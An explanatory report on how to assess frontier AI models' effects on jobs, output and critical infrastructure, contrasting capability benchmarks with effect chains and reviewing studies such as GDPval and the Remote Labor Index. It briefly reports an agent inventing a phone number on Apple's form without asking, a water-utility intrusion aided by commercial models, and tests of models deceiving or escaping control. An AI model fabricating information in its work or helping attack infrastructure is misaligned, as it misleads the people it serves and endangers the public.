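# Assessing the effects of frontier AI models on the economy and critical infrastructure

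## What would it mean to assess a model's effects on the economy and critical infrastructure?

Assessing an AI model's effects means estimating what changes in the world, and by how much, because the model exists and people use it. Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, can affect hiring, economic output, bank lending, electricity and drinking water.

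Companies and government institutes already test frontier models, but mostly with the narrower aim of finding out what a model can do. A common tool is the capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can show that a model writes working code, but not whether anybody will use that ability to attack a power grid, or what would follow if they did. Scores can mislead even about ability, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues.

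The word "frontier" has no fixed technical boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so the models that qualify change as the technology does. The definition also includes agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. Including them is sensible for infrastructure because an agent with a login can change things on a water utility's computers itself, whereas a model that only answers questions affects the utility through the person who reads the answer.

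### What safety evaluations have covered

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) defines safety evaluation as measuring risks of harm, or harm that has already happened, to people or broader systems. The evaluator chooses a harm, measures something observable that represents it, and judges the result against a standard for what is safe enough. Two competent evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same model because they can choose different harms or different standards.

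In practice, evaluators have focused on a few harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice among the forum's member developers, lists assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model conducts on its own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and escape their control. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that companies and the government institutes in the US and the UK worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber risk.

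Harms such as weapon-making are severe and well suited to testing. An evaluator can list the steps needed to make a weapon and check whether a model helps with the hard ones. A fall in demand for junior accountants is harder to test for because it has no such list of steps and can happen without anyone intending it.

General surveys of AI risk cover a wider range of harms. The World Internet Conference counts failures of critical systems among the risks that have already done tangible harm, and describes effects on employment and education as accumulating slowly. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, also covers labour markets alongside malicious use and malfunction, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The experts added that the social impact of a given level of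 capability depends on where people deploy the systems and how others respond. These surveys include risks to jobs and infrastructure, but the usual pre-release tests measure little about either beyond the cyber threat.

### Critical infrastructure, and the computers that run it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, telecoms, transport and payments. A 2001 US law defines it as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists 16 sectors. They include water and financial services, so critical infrastructure and the economy overlap.

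Officials have had trouble deciding what counts as critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service reports that a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Officials have since put more weight on functions that must continue and less on guarding individual sites. Focusing on functions also suits an assessment of a model's effects better, because residents care about whether they have running water rather than which server survived.

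A water utility's office IT handles email, billing, payroll and customer records. Its operational technology (OT) runs the plant, using sensors that measure pressure and tank levels and controllers that operate pumps and valves. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. An intruder who wrecks the billing system costs the utility money but leaves the water running, while one who takes over the pump controllers may stop the water.

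Utilities often connect their office networks to the operational technology (OT) that runs the plant so that office staff can see plant readings, but intruders can try to reach the plant through the same connection. In January 2026, an unknown intruder broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico, using commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the technical work. The intruder then tried to reach the plant and failed. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, reports no evidence of a breach of the OT. A tally of "AI-assisted attacks on water utilities" would count this case the same as one that cut off a city's water.

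### Four routes

A model can affect the economy or an essential service by four routes.

The first is attack, as in Monterrey: someone uses the model against a system.

The second is dependence, where an operator relies on the model and it fails with no attacker involved. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a model failure at a bank, which might produce an unneeded fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water. This probably understates the risk at banks, since a fraud model that blocked every card payment on a Saturday would cause a serious outage, but the same kind of fault does far more harm in some places than in others. *Load-Bearing* also points out that AI itself depends on infrastructure, because it needs data centres, which need power, water and telecoms.

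The third route is through work. A model that does its job well changes which tasks are worth paying a person to do, so this effect doesn't depend on anything going wrong. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes the economic impact of frontier AI as highly uncertain, even though further gains in capability are nearly certain, and attributes much of the uncertainty to benchmarks that don't match the work people are paid for.

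Banks and markets are the fourth. Traders, lenders and depositors react to what models produce or act on models' advice, which moves prices and credit. Weidinger and colleagues cite an early example in which an AI-generated image led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon. The US stock market briefly fell, without anyone having to break into a bank. Economists use "systemic risk" for the danger that trouble in one part of finance brings down the whole system, but the EU's AI Act gives the phrase a different, legal meaning.

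Effects through one route can increase effects through another. If a utility lets experienced operators go because software now does most of their work, it has fewer people who can run the pumps by hand when the software fails. Pendleton and colleagues expect this to become common as AI displaces labour, leaving humans less able to step in or reverse course.

### Five links from capability to consequence

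Each route runs through the same chain:

1. Capability: what the model can do, given certain tools and instructions.
2. Access and use: who gets the model, what they connect it to, and whether they rely on it.
3. Direct effect: the first change in a firm, a plant or a market.
4. Spread: what happens to everyone who depends on that firm, plant or market.
5. Recovery: how quickly people restore the service, or adapt to its loss.

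Any step between a model's capability and its effect on the economy or infrastructure can fail, so a test of the capability is weak evidence of the effect. In the Pentagon case, a model could make a convincing picture, someone posted it, newsrooms repeated it, and share prices fell briefly.

Many impressive capabilities never change how work is done. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, breaks jobs down into tasks, and a typical one for a bookkeeper is checking the firm's ledger against its bank statement. Suppose that a model can match payments to invoices and flag the ones that do not fit. For this capability to change anything, the owner of, say, a small building firm has to buy the software, give it access to the bank account and the ledger, and trust the result enough not to have somebody redo the work.

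If the owner does trust it, the direct effect is that the bookkeeper spends much less time on the task. Whether this is good or bad for the bookkeeper depends on what the owner does next, which may be to cut their hours or to have them chase late payers instead. The effect's spread depends on how many other firms do the same. Demand for bookkeepers may fall, leaving fewer of the junior jobs in which accountants learn the trade, or bookkeeping may become so cheap that small firms start paying for it for the first time. A mistake that the model makes consistently would also appear in many ledgers at once and affect the lenders who rely on them. Recovery for a bookkeeper who has lost the job means finding other work at similar pay. For the firms, it means correcting the accounts, which requires someone there who can still read a ledger.

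A pump controller illustrates the route of dependence. A model forecasts demand for water and schedules the pumps to save electricity, and it does this well in trials. At the second link, the utility decides whether the model may only advise an operator or may change the controller's settings itself. (An attacker at this link must instead get from the office network to the plant, and the Monterrey intruder stopped at that point.) One hot evening the forecast is too low, the pumps stay off and the storage tank drains. If an operator notices the falling level and starts a pump by hand, the chain ends there and customers don't learn of it.

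If nobody notices, pressure drops across the town. CISA's *Water and Wastewater Systems Sector* lists firefighters and hospitals as the next to suffer, followed by energy, food and transport. Such connections are often hard to see beforehand. *SoK* (2026), a study of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, treats technical, informational and organisational couplings between systems as separate channels through which a failure can spread. To recover, staff have to take manual control, refill the tank and check that the water is safe. How long that takes depends mainly on spare equipment, contingency plans and whether anyone on shift has run the station by hand before, and has little to do with the model.

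The pump failure is over in hours or days and leaves an obvious trace. The change in bookkeeping takes years and is hard to separate from other changes in the economy. An assessor therefore needs quite different methods for the two, even though the links are the same.

### The baseline

An effect is a difference between two worlds:

effect = outcome with the model − outcome without the model

The second term, the baseline, is the hard part. Once a model is in use, nobody can observe the world in which it never appeared, so assessors have to construct a substitute. In the threat simulations that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices attempt the steps of an attack in a safe setting, some with the model and some without, and the evaluator compares their success rates. There is no such clean comparison for jobs at the scale of a country. Ordinary accounting software was taking over parts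 of bookkeeping long before language models, so a fall in bookkeepers' employment after a model's release may have nothing to do with the model.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines the baseline as the tools, money and expertise that a model's user already has, so that evaluators can judge how much the model adds. That amount differs for a novice, a trained expert and a state, so a single figure for "the risk of the model" can be close to meaningless.

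In the Monterrey breach, Dragos found that the intruder relied on well-documented techniques and that the models mainly added speed. Attributing the whole breach to the models would therefore overstate their effect. But some of it should be attributed to them, because the intruder had shown no real knowledge of industrial systems and one of the models identified the link to the plant.

Assessors also have to choose what to remove from the imagined world. Removing one new model may make little difference if its competitors remain, but removing all of them may make a large one. A company deciding on a release will tend to ask about removing one model and a finance ministry about removing them all, and neither answer can replace the other. Pumps fail and tired operators misread gauges even without the model, so a fair assessment compares the model's errors with these failures.

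An assessment should count benefits as well as harms, because the same subtraction produces both. For example, skill at finding software flaws helps the people who patch them as well as attackers. CSIS reports that the AI systems in a US defence research competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. It also reports that Hugging Face, an AI company that OpenAI's models broke into during an internal test in July 2026, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Similarly, if the building firm gets more done because its bookkeeper has time to spare, the assessment should count the extra output as well as any wages lost.

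An assessment that left out benefits would make almost any useful tool look like a mistake. But combining gains and losses into one number would hide who is affected, and cheaper bookkeeping in one town does not help another town whose water tank is empty. It seems better to list gains and losses separately, note who is affected by each, and only then consider how large a loss must be to matter legally.

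### The three-layer proposal of 2023

Much of this thinking goes back to a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They drew on safety engineering, where specialists had learned that checking each part of a complex system in isolation misses accidents caused by interactions among parts and people. They proposed evaluating AI at three layers: the system's capabilities, its interaction with the people who use it, and its impact on the larger systems around it, including society, the economy and the natural environment.

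The paper used misinformation to illustrate the three layers. At the first layer, an evaluator tests whether a model produces false statements, at the second whether people believe them, and at the third whether trust in shared sources of information declines. Evaluators can work on all three at once. For the third layer, the paper suggested staged releases (a few users first, wider access as evidence comes in), pilot studies, forecasts or simulations before deployment, and impact assessments after it. The five-link chain is similar, but it puts the steps in causal order and makes recovery a separate link.

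The group collected the safety evaluations of generative AI it knew of up to October 2023 and found few at the second or third layer. That count is now three years old, and the idea has since become more widely accepted, at least in writing. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites Microsoft's governance framework and later Google DeepMind work as acknowledging that harm arises from the interaction between technology and social conditions, and it extends the third layer into a method for assessing how vulnerable or resilient a society is. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is a second-layer platform for measuring effects on users, and it emphasizes sustained conversations over single answers.

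What developers publish has changed less. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources for coverage of seven kinds of social impact, such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. They found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial, and in some areas declining. Their audit did not cover the third layer. It left out effects on society at large because those depend on deployment, and under labour it considered only the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unresolved how to infer real-world impact from capability tests, particularly where several AI agents interact.

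## How does this differ from a capability benchmark?

A capability benchmark covers only the first of the five links, while an effects assessment has to cover all five. This changes what the assessor measures, what data they need and how long they wait for an answer.

| | Capability benchmark | Effects assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | A model with a fixed set of tools and instructions | A model in use, with the people, firms and machines around it |
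| Unit | A score, such as the share of tasks solved | Dollars, jobs, hours of outage |
| Baseline | Other models, or people doing the same tasks | The same firm, plant or country without the model |
| Time span | Hours or days | Hours to weeks for an outage, years for jobs |
| Data needed | Tasks and a scoring rule | Usage logs, payrolls, prices and fault records, many of them private |
| Repeatability | High, for anyone with the tasks and the model | Low, since a labour market or a blackout cannot be rerun |
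| Cost of a wrong answer | A buyer picks the weaker model, or a tester misses a dangerous skill | A utility lacks backup staff, or a government pays to retrain the wrong people |

The difference in units is the hardest to get around. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives priority to a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and a benchmark score measures neither. Suppose a model finds 80% of the flaws planted in a security test. To estimate the expected hours without water from that score, an assessor would also need to know how many attackers will use the model, how many utilities run software with such flaws, and how quickly staff can restore the pumps.

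Errors in a benchmark are usually easy to correct, because someone can run the test again. They become harmful when people rely on the score for a decision it can't support, for example when a utility decides it doesn't need a night operator because a model scored well at forecasting demand.

### Why scores mislead in both directions

The second International AI Safety Report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the related problem that a system's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The tests can make a system look better or worse than it is.

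*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* gives reasons for both errors. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a model can become good at that kind of task without gaining the wider skill the test was supposed to represent. Test questions also leak into training data, sometimes word for word, and the model may then recall the answers. Some habits raise the score but do harm in use. For instance, a model that always guesses gets more marks on a multiple-choice medical exam, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure.

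Benchmark scores can be too low because a model fails for incidental reasons. An agent that could do the whole task may get stuck on a CAPTCHA, a limit on how often it can call a website, or a button that doesn't respond. Testers running hundreds of tasks can't step in each time, so they record a failure. Small budgets can also make scores too low. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have its Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Testers can't spend that much on each of several hundred tasks, but a state could easily spend it on trying to break into one particular utility.

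Benchmarks also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model:

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias is any predictable gap between the score and the model's real quality, such as the gain from leaked questions. Validity is how well the questions still separate the best models from one another, and the noise grows as validity falls. A question adds most to validity when it is about as hard as the best current models can manage. If every model solves it, or none does, it can't be used to tell which model is better. It also adds less if developers have trained on it or on close variants. The validity of a fixed set of questions therefore falls as models improve, and fewer and fewer experts can write replacements.

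Esposito and Zhang assume these relationships rather than estimating them from data, but the history of benchmarks broadly fits them. Systems passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its introduction. Once two models both score near the top of such a test, the remaining difference in their scores barely helps predict which will change more jobs.

### Trying the whole task

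An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long, messy tasks in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. Evaluators then read the record of what the agent did instead of reducing it to a score.

In the first evaluation in the open-world paper's series, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was kept easy on purpose, to test whether the agent could handle the rest of the job, which included security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

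People stepped in five times. Four were because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and only one was because the agent had lost track of the login details it had been given. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

A pass/fail test would have recorded a pass. According to the logs, the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form without asking anybody. The published app also has a sound switch that does nothing, which Apple's reviewers let through. A bank considering letting a similar agent file reports with its regulator would probably care more about the invented phone number than about the pass.

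The method has serious limitations. A single run can't establish how often the agent would succeed, and results can vary more between runs than between models, so open-world evaluations can't rank models. Experts have to judge the results, and the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The internet also changes, so repeating a test a year later doesn't reproduce the original conditions. The evaluators also told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, and they concede that this may have encouraged it to invent the number.

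Even a perfect open-world evaluation would only be a more realistic test of capability. The team warned Apple that agents might soon submit apps in bulk. A test of one agent with one app can't show whether people will use agents this way or whether anybody will want the apps, which are questions about the later links.

### The work that benchmarks cover

A benchmark can also accurately measure the wrong work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks in total. It used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills in O*NET. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

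The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, citing this study, reports that mathematics and coding account for 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. Wang and colleagues themselves give the computer and mathematical field a larger share of employment, 7.6%. The field's share of benchmarking effort is therefore about eleven times its share of jobs by the first estimate and about five times by the second.

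These agents work on computers, which explains the lack of benchmarks for roofers or nurses, but desk work is also underrepresented. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. The researchers attribute this mainly to convenience, because it is easier to build a test from tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

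One reasonable defence of the emphasis on coding is that software can do work in almost any field, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that programs well may affect many people who aren't programmers. Matching benchmarks to employment would also be a poor rule for critical infrastructure. A control room may need only a few operators per shift to keep the power on, so a benchmark weighted by headcount would barely count their work. An assessor would do better to weight such tasks by the consequences of mistakes.

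### How an effect shrinks along the chain

The best evidence on the later links comes from software, the field that benchmarks cover most heavily, because programmers leave a record at each stage. They save their changes in small bundles called commits, then propose a set of changes as a pull request, which colleagues review before it joins the main version. The project later publishes a release that people can install.

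In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

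AI caused only part of this increase. For a baseline, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. In the simplest analysis, adoption raised output by 42% on average. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, which is plausible, but 1.46 is still one estimate within a wide range.

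The extra code then had to be reviewed. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is reassuring, but the study has no data on outages or on faults that surface later. It also didn't measure whether customers got more value for what they paid.

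He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case. It put no limit on spending for AI tools, and monthly spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022, but in older ones it was only 12% and not statistically significant. A bank or utility that runs on old code may therefore gain much less than the headline figure.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effects of AI coding tools further, to the people who use the software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI undetected. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that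 work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by "weak links". Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human work such as reviewing and testing, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They fitted a model of this to the results for line completion. With their fitted values, the standard formula for such a stage is

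output = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where both quantities are multiples of their level before AI. The human work stays constant. Line completion raised the lines of code written by 228%, so the first input is 3.28, and each output becomes the input to the next stage:

| Stage | Measured rise | Rise from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
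| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

If AI wrote unlimited code, the first term would fall to zero and the next stage could rise by at most 59%. The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to match these results. When they applied the model to agents that work alongside the programmer, it predicted much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than they had measured. They infer that agents also help with the later stages. If so, the bottleneck can move, and future models could increase releases by more than 30%.

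App store data show what happens to software after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores that Demirer and colleagues tracked. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

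The study has other weaknesses. It covers public code and app stores but leaves out companies' internal software, where many economic gains would appear. Developers may also take up a new tool just when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, and found that commits rose by 23% after adoption. That is far below the increase for AI agents, but it suggests that timing may explain part of that increase. The figure for releases is based on the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted AI.

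*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between use and output, on data from before coding agents were common. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (small units of code) in the US, and that this raised developers' output by 3.6%. The measures differ too much for a direct comparison with the other two studies. But all three suggest that, at least so far, an assessor would badly overestimate AI's effect on the economy by inferring it from the change in how code is written.

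### What benchmarks do better

Both studies of coding tools had to separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice, a problem that a benchmark avoids. Gains at the company grew while Anthropic released three new models, so either better models or more practice could explain the growth. He and colleagues looked for a jump after each release, but when they tested the method on an invented release in a month without one, they found a jump just as large. Demirer and colleagues concluded that better models were the main cause, because people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks produced sharply more after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The question remains open, and it matters to anyone assessing a particular model.

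An evaluator can run two models on the same benchmark tasks and attribute the difference in scores to the models. Other groups can repeat the test and compare results. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* argues that benchmarks are better at showing differences between models than at showing how a capability will create economic value. That is a drawback for a finance ministry, but a firm choosing between two models needs that comparison.

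Benchmarks also produce results much faster. A score can be ready on the day a model comes out, whereas the software company took ten months to reach its target. This makes benchmarks useful as an early warning, because data on effects exist only once the effects have begun. A sudden rise in scores for finding software flaws, for example, could give utilities time to patch their systems before attackers use the new capability.

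*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* disputes that benchmarks give good early warning of new abilities. It argues that a new ability tends to appear first as a rare success that takes a lot of money and some human help, and that an average over hundreds of cheap attempts will hide it. That seems right for abilities that are only just within reach, where a warning is most useful. But nobody can afford a $20,000 experiment for every skill of every new model. Evaluators can use benchmarks to decide which experiments are worth the money, and a sharp rise in a score on work that a power or water company depends on would be a good reason to run one.

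## How is a model's ability to do paid work measured?

Since most benchmarks leave out most jobs, some researchers have started to build benchmarks from paid work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use work that professionals had already done, and have people compare a model's version with the human one. EconEvals uses language models to write most of the questions and judge the answers, which makes it cheap enough to extend to nearly every US occupation. It also estimates how many minutes a model could save on each task. All three still measure capability, the first link in the chain, but in units closer to those an assessor needs.

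### GDPval

Adoption can take years, so OpenAI wanted evidence of a model's economic relevance before adoption data exist. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it takes the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

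Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, 30 for each occupation. A task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or audio, and the product the professional delivered. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks publicly and bases its scores on them. Each of the 220 takes a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at typical wages.

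Other professionals in the same occupation grade a model by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled products. Each model needs nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all, and one comparison takes more than an hour on average. Removing the labels did not fully hide who made each product, because the models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two professionals agreed only 71% of the time, so it is often unclear which product is better.

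When GDPval launched in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its products as good as the professional's or better. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but testers still use the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns, or rounds of work, per GDPval task, against 60 for Claude Opus 5. The number of turns does not indicate whether a professional would prefer the result.

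A win rate doesn't show how much time a model saves either, because somebody has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the product, and does the task personally if the product isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 worked for about 4.5 minutes, review took 109 minutes, and the expert needed 404 minutes to do the work alone. The model's win rate was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes.

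| OpenAI model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as an expert but would have saved the expert only about 11% of their time, and GPT-4o would have slowed the expert down. By this formula, a model as fast as GPT-5 has to win about 28% of comparisons before it saves any time. Even a model that always won would speed up the work only 3.6 times, because its output would still need the 109 minutes of review.

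The real saving could be larger, since experts get quicker at reviewing and human work often needs review too. It could also be smaller, because the formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing products, they classed about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. At a water utility, the losses from one such mistake could exceed everything saved by using the model.

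GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. Each request contains all the context, and OpenAI left out work that depends on personal data, proprietary software or talking to people. In one experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length, for example by omitting where in the files to find certain data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

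### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether an agent can complete a whole freelance project (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients commission work, and bought samples of their finished jobs for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from other sources and discarded any that did not suit a standard test, which left 240. Each project includes the brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, the hours it took and its price. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

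One project is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects span 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, teamwork, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

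Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. An evaluation takes about 11 minutes on average, which seems short for finding a subtle error in a building plan. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the AI's work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as the AI's work becomes more complex.

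When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By value, it completed $1,720 of the $143,991 in projects, or 1.2%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Scale AI's results table, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an earlier, provisional score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model.

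Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the testers also changed the set-up. The original limit was $30 of computing per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports new limits of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The agents also got more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises their work until it approves the result or the money runs out.

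Those budgets affect what the automation rate means for freelancers. If every Fable 5 run used its full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average human price. This is an upper bound, because most runs stop before the limit. But it leaves out the cost of finding the one acceptable product in six. Mazeika and colleagues have a measure that takes account of price, which they call autoflation:

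autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest successful method for each project ÷ cost using only people)

A project adds to the measure only if an AI completes it at a lower cost than the freelancer. The measure still assumes that the client knows which AI products are good.

### Why the scores started so far apart

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's standard is in one respect harsher, because a usable product still loses if the grader prefers the professional's, so a stricter standard on the Remote Labor Index can't explain much of the gap. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses on GDPval classed only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. If any usable product had counted as a pass, GPT-5 would have passed roughly 80% of the time.

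The work differs far more. Typical GDPval products are documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects include animation, architecture, product design and audio. For the freelance projects, an agent has to operate graphical software and then look at or listen to the result, which agents did badly in 2025. Evaluators found that 46% of the agents' products were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts that can be made with code alone.

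Freelance briefs also give less detail than GDPval's task descriptions. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a commentary on the two benchmarks, suggests that AI might do well on GDPval partly because it is suited to detailed task descriptions.

The length of a task seems to matter less than one might expect. Graders preferred models' work less often on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the freelance projects. Current models can finish coding work that takes a person hours in minutes, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

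Even a perfect score on either benchmark wouldn't show that a model can take over a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with practical usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. This limitation is serious for infrastructure, because both benchmarks leave out work like that of a control room operator, who watches live readings, uses the plant's own software and talks to crews in the field.

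### EconEvals

GDPval covers fewer than 5% of US occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, by Alexander Wan of Stanford University and colleagues, introduced EconEvals to cover all of O*NET. O*NET lists 1,016 occupations, 2,087 detailed work activities and 18,796 tasks. Several occupations can share an activity, such as "Maintain medical records", but each task belongs to one occupation.

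The team preferred questions that people had really put to chatbots. They started with 4.5 million conversations from public collections, but comparing each one with every activity would have taken 9.4 billion checks. They narrowed the search in four steps:

1. They turned every conversation and every O*NET task into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
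2. They checked the ten closest conversations for each task and kept the 200 activities with the most genuine matches.
3. For those activities, they retrieved the 300 closest conversations per task. Language models then rejected poor matches over six rounds, with the cheapest model going first.
4. They removed homework, jokes and requests that a text-only model can't answer, and kept the message most relevant to the activity.

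The search found at least 50 questions for each of 143 activities (6.9% of the total) and cost less than $800. The team checked 50 of the matches and judged 91% correct. They estimate that even a search costing 300 times as much would have found enough questions for only 806 activities (39%). Most kinds of work therefore hardly appear in these public chats.

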